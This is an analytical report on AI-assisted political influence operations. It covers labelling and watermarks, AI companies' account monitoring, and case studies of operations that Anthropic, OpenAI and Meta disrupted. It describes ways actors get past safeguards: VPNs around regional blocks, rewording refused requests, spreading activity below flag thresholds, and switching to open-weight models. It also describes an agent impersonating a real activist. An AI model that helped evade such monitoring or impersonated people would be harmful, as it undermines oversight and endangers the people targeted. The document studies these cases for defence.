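From 1 January 2027, large platforms in California must detect provenance data and show it to users, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for large online platforms*. A separate bill, described in the California Assembly's *AB 2713* (2026), would stop them from knowingly removing such data from files that users download. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announces a ban on deleting digital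 watermarks, which appears to be the same measure. If platforms comply, they will fix much of the problem that the 2025 tests found, but only for files that were already marked when uploaded.

### Political ads without labels

US political ads are a test of whether campaigns disclose AI when they have no need to hide who they are. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political ads, found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI up to 11 October 2026. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of them had no disclosure.

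In May, 48% of the 33 AI ads then known had a disclaimer, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. Disclosure therefore seems to have become less common as the ads multiplied. The exact shares are uncertain because of how the researchers found the ads. They followed news reports, searched for disclaimers and looked for AI visuals in their own tracking, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Searching for disclaimers makes labelled ads easier to find, so the true share without a label may be higher.

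Many of these ads broke no law. The federal government doesn't require an AI label. More than 30 states had passed rules on AI in political ads by June, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), but the rules vary widely. WashU Law's *Political Media* notes that many apply only in the last 60 to 120 days before an election and only to fake scenes of candidates. Such rules might not cover a video of an invented nurse.

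Enforcement is also at an early stage. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) reported in September that state laws had not stopped undisclosed AI ads. Oregon was investigating Jonathan Lockwood, a losing congressional candidate, over a series of AI videos. OPB (2026) called the investigation a test case for a two-year-old law.

Commercial advertisers may be worse at labeling AI content. Rijo (2026) reports in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* that Resemble AI, a company that sells deepfake detection, flagged 3,379 ad files from 509 brands on Facebook and Instagram as containing AI media and found a disclosure on two of them. The flagged files were about one in 11 of the total, so if the detector wrongly flagged 1% of files without AI media, roughly 340 of the 3,379 would be errors. Errors on that scale would barely change the finding that disclosure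 was rare.

Stricter rules can restrict legitimate speech. A federal court blocked a California law against deceptive AI election content in October 2024, at least provisionally. Minnesota bans unauthorised deepfakes of candidates circulated to harm them or influence an election, and a label is no defence. A satirist who clearly marks a fake speech by a senator could still be at legal risk there.

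### Do labels change what people believe?

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling headlines "false", and it occurred whether the headlines were true or false. A charity that disclosed using AI to translate accurate news would therefore lose some trust.

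Labels may not make AI-written arguments less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Telling people that AI had written the messages did not significantly change that effect, how accurate people found them or whether people meant to share them, although nearly everyone believed the label.

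The two results are compatible. Readers need to trust the source of a headline that reports an event, but they can judge an argument for themselves. If this explains the difference, labels will be least effective against propaganda made of true but selective arguments, such as the case for 600 jobs at the mine. Neither experiment tested a label that revealed who paid for the message, which is what the valley's voters most need to know.

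### Marks as evidence for investigators

The main objection to provenance marks is that covert actors are the least likely to use them. The Wesleyan count strengthens this objection, since even campaigns that put their names on their ads mostly left AI labels off. Mako wants Europe to target how networks of agents coordinate, not just individual pieces of content.

But covert operators are often careless, like the Iranian ones who hid their locations and then named their institutions to Claude. Someone who copies an agent's output straight into 200 accounts may leave every watermark in place. If a mark identifies the developer, investigators know which company to ask, and that company can search its logs for the account. California requires hidden marks to include the time and a unique identifier, which should make the search much faster.

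Investigators can also combine posts that are too short to test separately. Suppose light editing has cut the share of favoured words from 40% to 27%, when chance alone would give 25%. One 20-word post is too short to show the difference, but 500 such posts contain 10,000 words, of which about 2,700 would be favoured instead of the expected 2,500. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 times. This calculation treats the word choices as independent, so investigators would have to count copied sentences only once. Combining posts also won't work for every watermark. In the *VOW* tests, detection of paraphrased text fell towards zero for one watermark as the detector used more words.

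Finding a watermark would still show only that AI wrote the posts. The council candidate's volunteers might use the same model to polish their own opinions, and their posts would carry the same watermark as the forty nurses' posts. To tell them apart, investigators need evidence about who controls the accounts.

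## How accounts are monitored and networks investigated

Investigators can often tell from several weeks of conversations whether a customer is running a covert campaign, but seldom from just one. OpenAI judges patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges because many of the requests it gets from malicious actors fall into a "gray zone" and could be innocent. Investigators also look for other accounts the same people control and for material they have published elsewhere.

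### Counting flags over time

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of legitimate conversations and correctly flags half of an actor's. The company investigates any account with at least three flags in 20 conversations. If the filter's mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that an honest account reaches three flags is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ − (20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹) − (190 × 0.01² × 0.99¹⁸) ≈ 0.1%

The subtracted terms are the chances of no flags, one flag and two flags. For an actor's account, the same calculation with 0.5 in place of 0.01 gives 99.98%.

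Suppose the company has a million accounts with 20 conversations each, and actors run 100 of those accounts. If investigators reviewed every flagged conversation, they would face about 200,000 false flags and 1,000 correct ones, so about one flag in 200 would be right. If they reviewed only accounts with at least three flags, they would have about 1,000 honest accounts and 100 run by actors, so about one account in 11 would be an actor's. If they required at least five flags, they would have about one honest account and 99 run by actors.

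That is too optimistic, because false flags are concentrated in certain accounts, such as those of campaign offices that write about elections all day and newsrooms that regularly cover propaganda. Suppose 2% of honest accounts belong to such customers, and the filter flags 30% of their conversations but only 0.4% of those from other honest accounts. The overall rate of false flags is still about 1%.

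| Threshold | Actors' accounts over it | Honest accounts over it, independent mistakes | Honest accounts over it, clustered mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three flags in 20 conversations | 100 | about 1,000 | about 19,400 |
| Five flags in 20 conversations | 99 | about 1 | about 15,200 |

When the filter's mistakes cluster on certain customers, only about one in 200 accounts over the lower threshold belongs to a malicious actor, which is no better than the rate among accounts flagged once. Nearly all the others belong to people who work in politics or journalism. Raising the threshold barely helps, because the filter keeps wrongly flagging the same customers. Investigators need a different kind of evidence, such as whether customers invent the people they quote.

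An actor can also stay below any threshold by using more accounts. If the mining consultancy spread 40 conversations evenly over 20 accounts, no account could reach three flags.

### Summaries of one account and clusters across many

Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation to examine one account in depth. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe the method in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A model first reduces each exchange, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, to a summary of a few hundred tokens. It can then read hundreds of summaries together and write a report on what the customer is doing. The report assigns a level of harm and cites the exchanges that support it.

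If the consultant asked for a reporter's biography on Monday, a rewritten news story on Wednesday and an irregular posting schedule on Friday, each request might pass a filter. The report would list them together. A reviewer who found it worrying would then read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others, because a list of only the most suspicious requests can make anyone look guilty. If the reviewer confirms a violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the customer.

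Staff judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough. At that accuracy rate, a report based on 200 summaries would include about eight that weren't accurate enough, so reviewers need to read the originals. The test used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and covered customers who let Claude operate a computer. Apart from the work of known testers, the worst misuse found was some advertising spam, so the test provides little evidence about how well the method catches propaganda.

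Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns across many accounts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model writes a short description of each conversation, and software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers that place similar descriptions close together. The software groups neighbouring descriptions, and a model gives each group a title and summary. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category.

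In one case, Clio grouped many accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Clio compares meaning, so it can also group requests that a search for identical wording would miss. A run cost $48.81 per 100,000 conversations in 2024. At that rate, the company in the earlier filter example would pay about $4,900 a day to cover its 10 million daily conversations.

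A cluster shows only that conversations are similar; a hundred students asking about the same homework would form one. Clio can't establish what users intend. It is also poor at detecting rare behaviour, so a careful operator with a dozen unusual conversations could go undetected. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on clusters.

### Linking accounts to one operator

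Once one account looks suspicious, investigators search for others that share something with it. Almost every link has an innocent explanation as well.

| Shared feature | What it may show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | One customer pays for all the accounts | An agency pays for its staff |
| Device or network address | One person or office uses them | A university, a library or a popular VPN |
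| Website infrastructure | One operator built the sites | A web designer with many clients |
| Reused instructions | One team wrote the prompts | A template from a public course |
| Hours of activity | One team works the same shift | Ordinary office hours |

Some links are much stronger than others. Anthropic connected the French agency's 70 fake news sites to one account through an identifier they all shared on their hosting service. That is better evidence than a shared VPN server, which thousands of strangers may use. OpenAI found a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that outside researchers had reported as a source of phishing messages.

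Weak links between accounts can add up to strong evidence if they are independent, but they often aren't. Three colleagues at a party's headquarters will share a payment card, a network address and a set of instructions, and will stop for lunch at the same time, because they work in the same office. A company that counted these as four separate signs of coordination would mistake the colleagues for a covert network.

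### Identity checks and regional blocks

OpenAI doesn't allow access to its models from Russia or China, and Anthropic blocks Iran. Operators of influence campaigns in all three countries used VPNs to get around the blocks, and the Iranian operators also used foreign phone numbers to pass Anthropic's checks. These cases show that a state institution with a modest budget can get past the blocks. The blocks may still deter others, but a company can't count the people who gave up.

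A stricter check could require a government identity document or a company registration. This would make it harder for a banned customer to return, or for one person to open 29 accounts, as an operator in Bangladesh did with Claude. It would be less effective against the mining consultancy, a real company with real papers, because it would identify the consultancy but not the consultancy's client.

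Criminals can also use someone else's account. In one of Anthropic's hacking cases, an attacker spent about three weeks using a stolen API key, the password that lets software call a model. A propagandist could do the same, and an automatic ban would then cut off the key's owner.

Dissidents are among those with the most to lose from strict checks, because they may need a VPN and a false name for the same reasons a propagandist does. A reasonable compromise is to check users lightly if they only want to write, and much more strictly if they want an agent to post through many accounts.

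### Matching text with published posts

Investigators search websites and social media for the model's text to find out where it went. An exact match of a long sentence is good evidence, but a match of topic or opinion is weak because real people may hold the same view.

Accounts that post AI-generated text can lead investigators to more of the network. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how investigators matched ChatGPT's output with posts on X, then looked at who shared them. They found a second group of accounts that had not posted any text from ChatGPT. Accounts from both groups had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI concluded that the two groups were likely part of one operation.

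Investigators then try to establish who is responsible, which gets harder at each step. They may be certain that a post came from a particular account and fairly sure that one team ran ten accounts, but unable to say who hired the team. In the same report, OpenAI found police terminology in the operators' requests but could not identify their employer. Anthropic could not confirm who had paid for the articles on the French agency's sites.

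If the consultancy has invented forty nurses, the developer can close its account without knowing about the mine. Publicly accusing the mining company would require much better evidence, and a false accusation shortly before the referendum could itself mislead voters.

### Bans and new detections

Companies have milder options than a ban. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* mentions disabling the computer-use tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. For the marketing agent, a suspected customer could still write drafts but not publish them until someone has reviewed the account. This would delay an honest campaign by a day, which is much less harmful than losing its account in the last week before a vote.

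Investigators also have to decide when to act. If they ban the first account they find, the operator learns they are watching and may change everything else, but the campaign continues while they wait to map the network. Waiting makes more sense when the posts have no audience than after a newspaper has quoted one.

After banning an operation, Anthropic builds automated detections based on the operation's behaviour, such as a distinctive request format. These are harder to evade than a list of banned email addresses, but they can also flag innocent people who work in a similar way. For example, one Kenyan operator used the same template for fake political posts and retail advertising. A company should therefore test a new detection on ordinary traffic and check whom it flags before acting on the results.

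A ban by an AI company does not remove the operators' social media accounts. A Philippine news site found part of one network still posting on X after OpenAI banned its operators from ChatGPT.

### What each company can see

How much of this work a company can do depends on how customers reach the model.

| Route | What the developer can see | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer product, such as ChatGPT | Conversations, log-ins and payments | What users do with text they copy |
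| API | Everything the customer's software sends to the model | The people behind the software, and posts it publishes separately |
| A business's own application | The business's combined traffic | Which of its customers sent each request, unless the business says so |

Tamkin and colleagues' published results cover only the free and individual paid versions of Claude. Anthropic's safety investigations also include some of the API traffic it handles directly, but exclude certain trusted organisations whose contracts bar Anthropic from retaining their data. These organisations may have good reasons for this, such as protecting medical records, but it means Anthropic cannot later search their conversations for patterns.

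Shorter retention has a similar effect. If a company deletes everything after 30 days and the consultancy triggers a flag every 20 days, the consultancy's record will never contain more than two flags. A company could keep the flags for six months and delete the conversations sooner. That would protect most of what people wrote, but reviewers would have less evidence to clear someone the filter had wrongly flagged.

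The small software business behind the marketing agent has no investigators, but it knows things that the developer doesn't. It can see which customer sent each request, which social media accounts that customer has connected and which websites the agent publishes to. Once a week, someone could list:

- customers who publish under several names without declaring a connection
- near-identical posts that different customers sent on the same day
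- new customers who use a card or website that belongs to a banned one

Checking ten customers for 15 minutes each would take two and a half hours. The business should ask a customer for an explanation before banning them, and pause only the publishing tool in the meantime. If the developer accepts coded customer identifiers, the business can also attach one to each request it sends, so that the developer could suspend one customer instead of the whole business. Summarizing 5,000 conversations automatically would cost about $2.50 at Clio's 2024 price, although setting up the system would cost far more.

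### Privacy and free speech

People tell chatbots things they would not post in public, including how they vote. To find patterns, a company must use software to read conversations from customers who have done nothing wrong. Clio's ordinary research runs discard small groups and remove summaries that contain private information. Its safety runs keep small groups, because discarding them might hide a network of eight accounts. They also keep summaries that contain private information and allow staff to trace results back to accounts.

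Anthropic replies that only a few authorised staff can see the safety results, and that reviewers open conversations that have already been flagged. Sumers and colleagues add that summaries have the same access restrictions as the original text. These limits protect users better against a curious employee than against a court order or a future policy change.

Even the research runs may expose private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted conversations in a local copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk. Outside auditors of its research programme could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the auditors did not consider this kind of attack.

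The free-speech objection is at least as serious. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Clio to look for election abuse, and most of the election-related activity it removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. Anthropic's rules prohibited this at the time but now mostly allow it. The monitoring may have worked as intended and still removed a lot of speech that Anthropic no longer considers a problem, because better detection can't prevent such removals if a rule is too broad.

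A company that couldn't look for patterns would have to rely more on single-message filters or broad bans, which are worse for honest campaigners. Monitoring can also reveal a filter's mistakes. Clio showed that Anthropic's classifiers were wrongly flagging job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A similar check on political conversations could find newsrooms and campaign offices that a filter keeps wrongly flagging. Banned customers should also be told why and be able to appeal to a person who knows the country's politics, with faster appeals during an election.

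### Sharing what investigators find

Companies share indicators, details that let others recognise an operation, such as web domains, account names and email addresses. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator, and research by the All Eyes on Wagner project led it to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI connected an operation described in one of Anthropic's public reports to an actor that OpenAI had banned the year before. It has also exchanged information with Meta about scammers.

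Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly labels a campaign office as a covert network and circulates its email address, three others may close its accounts, and each may take the others' bans as confirmation. Companies should send the evidence and their level of confidence along with the indicator, and tell every recipient if their assessment changes. Sharing the domain of a fake newspaper is also safer than sharing the names of everyone who wrote to it.

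Governments may know who commissioned an operation, which AI companies can rarely find out. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate. But some governments want lists of their critics' accounts, so companies need to decide in advance which requests they will refuse.

In the United States, this cooperation had weakened by the November 2026 midterms. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that the federal government was working less closely with states and industry. The Washington Post blamed the Trump administration's cuts to election security for making foreign threats harder to counter, according to Political Wire's *With Threats to Midterms, States Say Trump Isn’t Helping* (2026). According to Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026), CNN reported two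 days before the vote that federal channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016, citing interviews with nearly a dozen election security experts.

These reports describe weaker communication but don't measure how many operations went unnoticed as a result. US intelligence officials were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts. In July, Johnson (2026) reported in *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* that states had also begun to build their own defence networks. These networks can pass warnings between counties but have no foreign intelligence of their own. A county official who finds a false notice about polling hours can still report it to the platform, but may never hear that federal analysts have already linked the website behind it to a foreign government.

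## What disrupted operations show, and where their actors go next

AI companies publish threat reports about influence operations they have caught and banned. These reports are the best evidence of how real people respond to safeguards, because the actors had their own goals and could lie, reword a request or go elsewhere. In the 2026 cases, when a model refused a request, the actors usually reworded it or carried on without the model. The operation with the highest impact rating used AI mostly for office paperwork.

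### Four operations that used Claude

The French agency behind the 70 fake news sites, LKM Company, registered its domains within ten weeks in mid-2025. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on the articles. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalists' work, in about 20 languages. The articles' politics varied with the audience, which is why Anthropic thinks the agency was selling influence to clients. The best clue to a client is 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, which typically supported the country's government on mineral deals and the conflict with Rwanda.

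Anthropic says it disrupted this network early, before it could build a real audience. That seems generous to Anthropic, because the sites had already published at least 8,913 articles and had months to find readers, yet most of the articles drew little visible response.

The Malaysian operation was a commercial platform that Anthropic linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it. The actor used Claude to build software that combined census data with millions of voter records and looked for divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The platform ran about a thousand fake X accounts and let its user set how many artificial views each target received. One request in support of the prime minister was for a million views. A fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, rewrote real Malaysian reporting and republished articles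 from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets without crediting them.

Claude refused some of this work. It identified one fabricated dossier as material for political defamation, and it objected to language that openly described a psychological operation. The actor negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. A refusal that depends on how the user describes a task is easy to get around. Much of the rest was ordinary programming, and a dashboard that tracks likes and views looks the same whether the accounts are real or fake.

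In Bangladesh, one person in the Gaibandha district wrote a program called "fake_news_3.py" that used Claude to produce batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, so the program must have run about 100 times, or three or four times for each of its 29 accounts. A second script queued the finished videos on YouTube. The stories supported the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024, though Anthropic found no evidence that the party was involved. The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake" and targeted rural supporters with limited literacy.

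This operation needed very little supervision, but its program was hardly an agent, because it fixed every step in advance and Claude filled in the text. An operation linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an opposition movement in exile, came much closer to using one. Its members shared an AI agent called "Viktor", which kept long-term memory files and could continue producing content without someone directing each session.

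One member had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and told it that it was now that person. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know that AI was involved. The operation also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, and sorted people by details such as their city, occupation and arrest history.

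| Operation | Refusals Anthropic describes | Known dates | How Anthropic found it | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French agency's news sites | None | Sites set up in mid-2025, ban no earlier than December | Its own investigations in the region | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | Several, some of them partial | News site registered on 10 May 2026, ban by August | Internal detections | Two |
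| Bangladeshi fake-news program | None | Not given | Internal investigations | Three |
| MEK-linked shared agent | None | Not given | Internal investigations | Two |

Two of the ratings are questionable. Anthropic found the Bangladeshi videos on several channels across three platforms but saw no sign of an audience beyond those channels, which seems to fit Category Two better. The MEK-linked operation's Category Two rating follows the scale's rules but understates the harm the operation could do. An Iranian who confides in a fake activist could be in serious danger if the wrong person reads the conversation.

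Anthropic's other five influence cases include one more clear refusal. A Russian-speaking actor in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants in order to draw security action against them. Claude refused, and the actor attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The propaganda continued, but the refusal may have protected the people Claude declined to name. Counting only the operations that a refusal stopped would miss this benefit.

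### The refused plan against Japan's prime minister

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The plan included flooding social media with negative comments, accusing Takaichi of far-right leanings, and sending politicians complaints from email accounts that posed as foreign residents. It also included stirring up anger about American tariffs to draw attention away from China.

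ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report followed most of the original plan and listed hashtags the operation had launched.

OpenAI's investigators found one of those hashtags on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artwork. The posts had almost no audience. A month after the campaign began, no YouTube video the investigators found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The user assessed that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

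The refusal may not have ruined the campaign, because this unit's posts usually failed anyway. By the user's account, it had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments. Campaigns that used ChatGPT to write their posts have often done just as badly. The "Tech and Tariffs" campaign, which OpenAI exposed in June 2026, used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons but reached only Category One.

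There is one small sign that the lack of help affected quality. The campaign's first hashtag was in slightly unnatural Japanese, and in November the accounts began using a more idiomatic version. ChatGPT might have caught the problem, but the operators also had access to other models, and people make such mistakes even with good tools.

The refusal was more clearly useful in combination with the user's continued access to ChatGPT. If OpenAI had banned the user immediately, it would have missed the status report on Takaichi, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead and which hashtags to look for. The user's reports also described a much larger effort to harass Chinese dissidents, including fake obituaries and forged documents. The disadvantage is that ChatGPT meanwhile edited paperwork for people who were harassing dissidents.

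### "Dark Clark" and its paperwork

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had exposed a Russian operation targeting several Latin American countries, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI named it "Dark Clark" after one of the people the operation had invented. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), Dark Clark was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted. Yet its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it to create campaign content.

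The operators used ChatGPT to help produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, as Antoniuk reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), and some of this propaganda circulated online. At least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

The operation's most elaborate hoax relied on schools following fake instructions. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how operatives posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. The operatives reported that some schools had complied and sent back photographs.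 Articles about the events then appeared in Peruvian and Polish media, and one drew a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

The operation also controlled a research organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented manager called Mia Clark. The centre hired real researchers in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI found more than 60 articles, many of them original research. Checking those articles could not have revealed who was paying the researchers.

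Even if AI models had refused every request for propaganda, much of "Dark Clark" would therefore have remained intact. The operators would still have had the centre, its staff and the false email address. The schools and newspapers could have done more to stop the hoax by calling the education authority.

Internal reports need to be treated cautiously as evidence, because OpenAI found that some exaggerated the operation's successes or claimed credit for events it had no part in. The articles about the schools did appear, but the claim that schools had obeyed the emails came from the operatives. The reports still helped investigators, and Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that they provided information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

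### Reach depended more on outlets than on text

OpenAI's October announcement also covered an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists and pitched their articles to real publications. Antoniuk reports that nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies.

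The French agency published about 90 times as many articles as the Iranians did, on sites it controlled, and got little response. The Iranians published in outlets that already had readers, so they needed far less text. Readership figures for individual articles would make this a better comparison, since a publication's followers don't all read everything it publishes.

The Russian network Rybar used ChatGPT to supply posts for accounts on X and Telegram. Some posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts probably mattered more than the use of AI. Similarly, the operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four, the highest rating among Anthropic's cases, with the help of a real radio station that broadcast its material every day.

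An actor can also try to borrow authority. The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed research institute in Israel. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts advertising its articles. OpenAI found that 34 articles in a sample of 36 attributed to the institute's experts were copied from elsewhere. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the institute listed at least three current or former Council experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

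That campaign reached only the lower end of Category Three, so an impressive list of names doesn't guarantee an audience either. But across these cases, the actors' greatest need rarely seems to have been more text, which strengthens the case for limits on publishing. The mining consultancy would find it much harder to get one of the forty nurses' opinions quoted in a regional newspaper than to produce all forty.

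### What Meta saw on its platforms

Social media companies can detect an operation's accounts even if the actor wrote the posts with a downloaded model.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which mostly covers the first half of the year, describes AI-generated content as nearly standard across many of the threats Meta tracks. For example, influence operators use AI-generated personas to address diasporas in their native languages. Meta had not yet seen threat actors use agents extensively at scale, and the few crude automated campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues reported in September fall well short of such use.

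Meta's main argument is that it can catch a fake account however convincing its posts are, because its detection relies on behaviour and technical signals. It considers platform defences a bottleneck for operations that use AI. Meta is assessing its own work, and it can't count the operations it missed. Still, the argument fits the Takaichi campaign, which lost almost 200 accounts within days. Meta also expects the defenders' advantage to be temporary.

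Small networks of fake accounts can attract followers. Meta removed an Iranian network of four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts that posed as American activists, students and graphic designers. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas*. Some of those followers may also have been fake.

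Meta also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan. It reported them as part of its work on fraud and thinks the owners were probably storing them until they were old enough to look established. A market in aged accounts would also help propagandists, because they could quickly replace banned accounts.

### Where blocked actors go

Meta summarises its experience as "Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". Its main example from influence operations is Doppelganger, a persistent Russian campaign. After years of pressure, the people behind it moved from one high-volume operation to smaller ones, with new efforts aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the United States.

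Opening another account is the easiest option for someone who loses access to a model. The Bangladeshi operator had 29 accounts, and Anthropic expects the people behind that operation to try again. Anthropic's new detections may catch the same program under a new account, but an operator who learns how they were detected can rewrite the program.

Some people instead buy access through a reseller. A propagandist who does so risks revealing campaign plans to criminals. Anthropic found criminals who advertised discounted access to Claude, secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and stole the Anthropic login details of anyone who signed up.

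Actors can also use several companies' models. The Kenyan operator whom Anthropic banned was a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. Politology, a Russian influence organisation with roots in the Wagner Group's network, paid for both ChatGPT and Claude, according to an INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner investigation that Lautman describes. Anthropic linked the operation in the Central African Republic to Politology, and OpenAI found possible connections between Politology and "Dark Clark" but couldn't establish that Politology ran it. Having two subscriptions doesn't prove that a ban made an actor move, because people also use more than one chatbot for ordinary reasons.

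Actors can escape AI providers' safeguards most completely by switching to an open-weight model. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future reported in September 2025 that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, was running its own uncensored models based on Meta's Llama 3 instead of relying on Western AI services. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy, which researchers at Vanderbilt University made public in 2025, describe a system that uses models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to profile people and write propaganda tailored to them. Such documents are better evidence of what a company planned or advertised than of how well the system worked.

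The user who planned the Takaichi campaign also described experiments with local models. One monthly report claimed that teams in the user's province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI couldn't confirm this. According to the user, the province had 300 people working on influence operations, which would have been enough to run its own models.

Yet actors with this option don't always take it. Two Chinese operations that OpenAI exposed in June used ChatGPT to write about American technology policy, although capable Chinese models were freely available. One probably belonged to a private company working for provincial government clients. OpenAI doesn't know why they chose an American model. They may have preferred its English or its images, or found it more convenient.

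The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The disadvantage is even smaller for most propaganda, because rewriting a news story or producing fifty short posts doesn't require the newest model. The gap matters more for work like the Malaysian platform, where Claude wrote complicated software. If the leading companies could reliably refuse to build such a platform, a determined actor might have to wait some months for an open-weight model that could do it. Once that model was released, its developer couldn't take back the copies people had downloaded.

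### Are the safeguards futile?

There is a simple argument that safeguards are futile. The Malaysian actor reworded the requests, the Bangladeshi operator had spare accounts, and the Takaichi campaign went ahead without ChatGPT. On this view, safeguards mainly inconvenience honest people, because anyone serious about propaganda can download a model and remove its refusals.

This is fairly convincing for a government with hundreds of staff and no deadline, but much less so for a small business trying to influence one vote. If the mining consultancy needs four working days after each ban to open new accounts, rebuild the agent's memory files and test its prompts, three bans use up 12 of the 40 working days in its eight-week campaign. A ban in the last week could be decisive, but it would barely affect a police unit that works on the same targets for years.

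The effect of losing access on quality is harder to establish. An awkward hashtag is weak evidence, and campaigns have failed both with and without the best models. A fair test would compare similar operations before and after they lost access, using the same accounts and audiences. The threat reports don't include such a test, but they support the modest claim that some actors prefer hosted models enough to accept the risk of using them.

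Using AI can carry a considerable risk of exposure for an influence operation. OpenAI points out in the Burke Institute case that even a supporting use of AI can expose a broader campaign. "Dark Clark" similarly gave itself away by using ChatGPT to report to its superiors.

But safeguards reduce an actor's secrecy only if the actor keeps using a monitored service. Someone who moves to an open-weight model gains secrecy, because the AI company can no longer see their plans and reports. Very aggressive refusals could therefore drive away some of the actors whom investigators most want to watch. A company could keep observing such a customer without knowingly writing propaganda by refusing the harmful request and delaying the ban, provided the delay doesn't put anyone in danger.

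### What the reports leave out

All this evidence is subject to selection bias. An operation appears in an AI company's threat report only if the actor used that company's model and the company noticed, established enough facts, and chose to publish the case. Anthropic acknowledges that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but are the most notable and novel activity it has identified.

Studying only the operations a company catches can make propagandists look much clumsier than they are, because careless operations are easier to catch. In a hypothetical year, 100 careless and 100 careful operations use one company's model. The company catches 60% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones, so it knows about 60 careless and 10 careful cases. About 86% of the cases it knows about are careless, compared with 50% of all operations.

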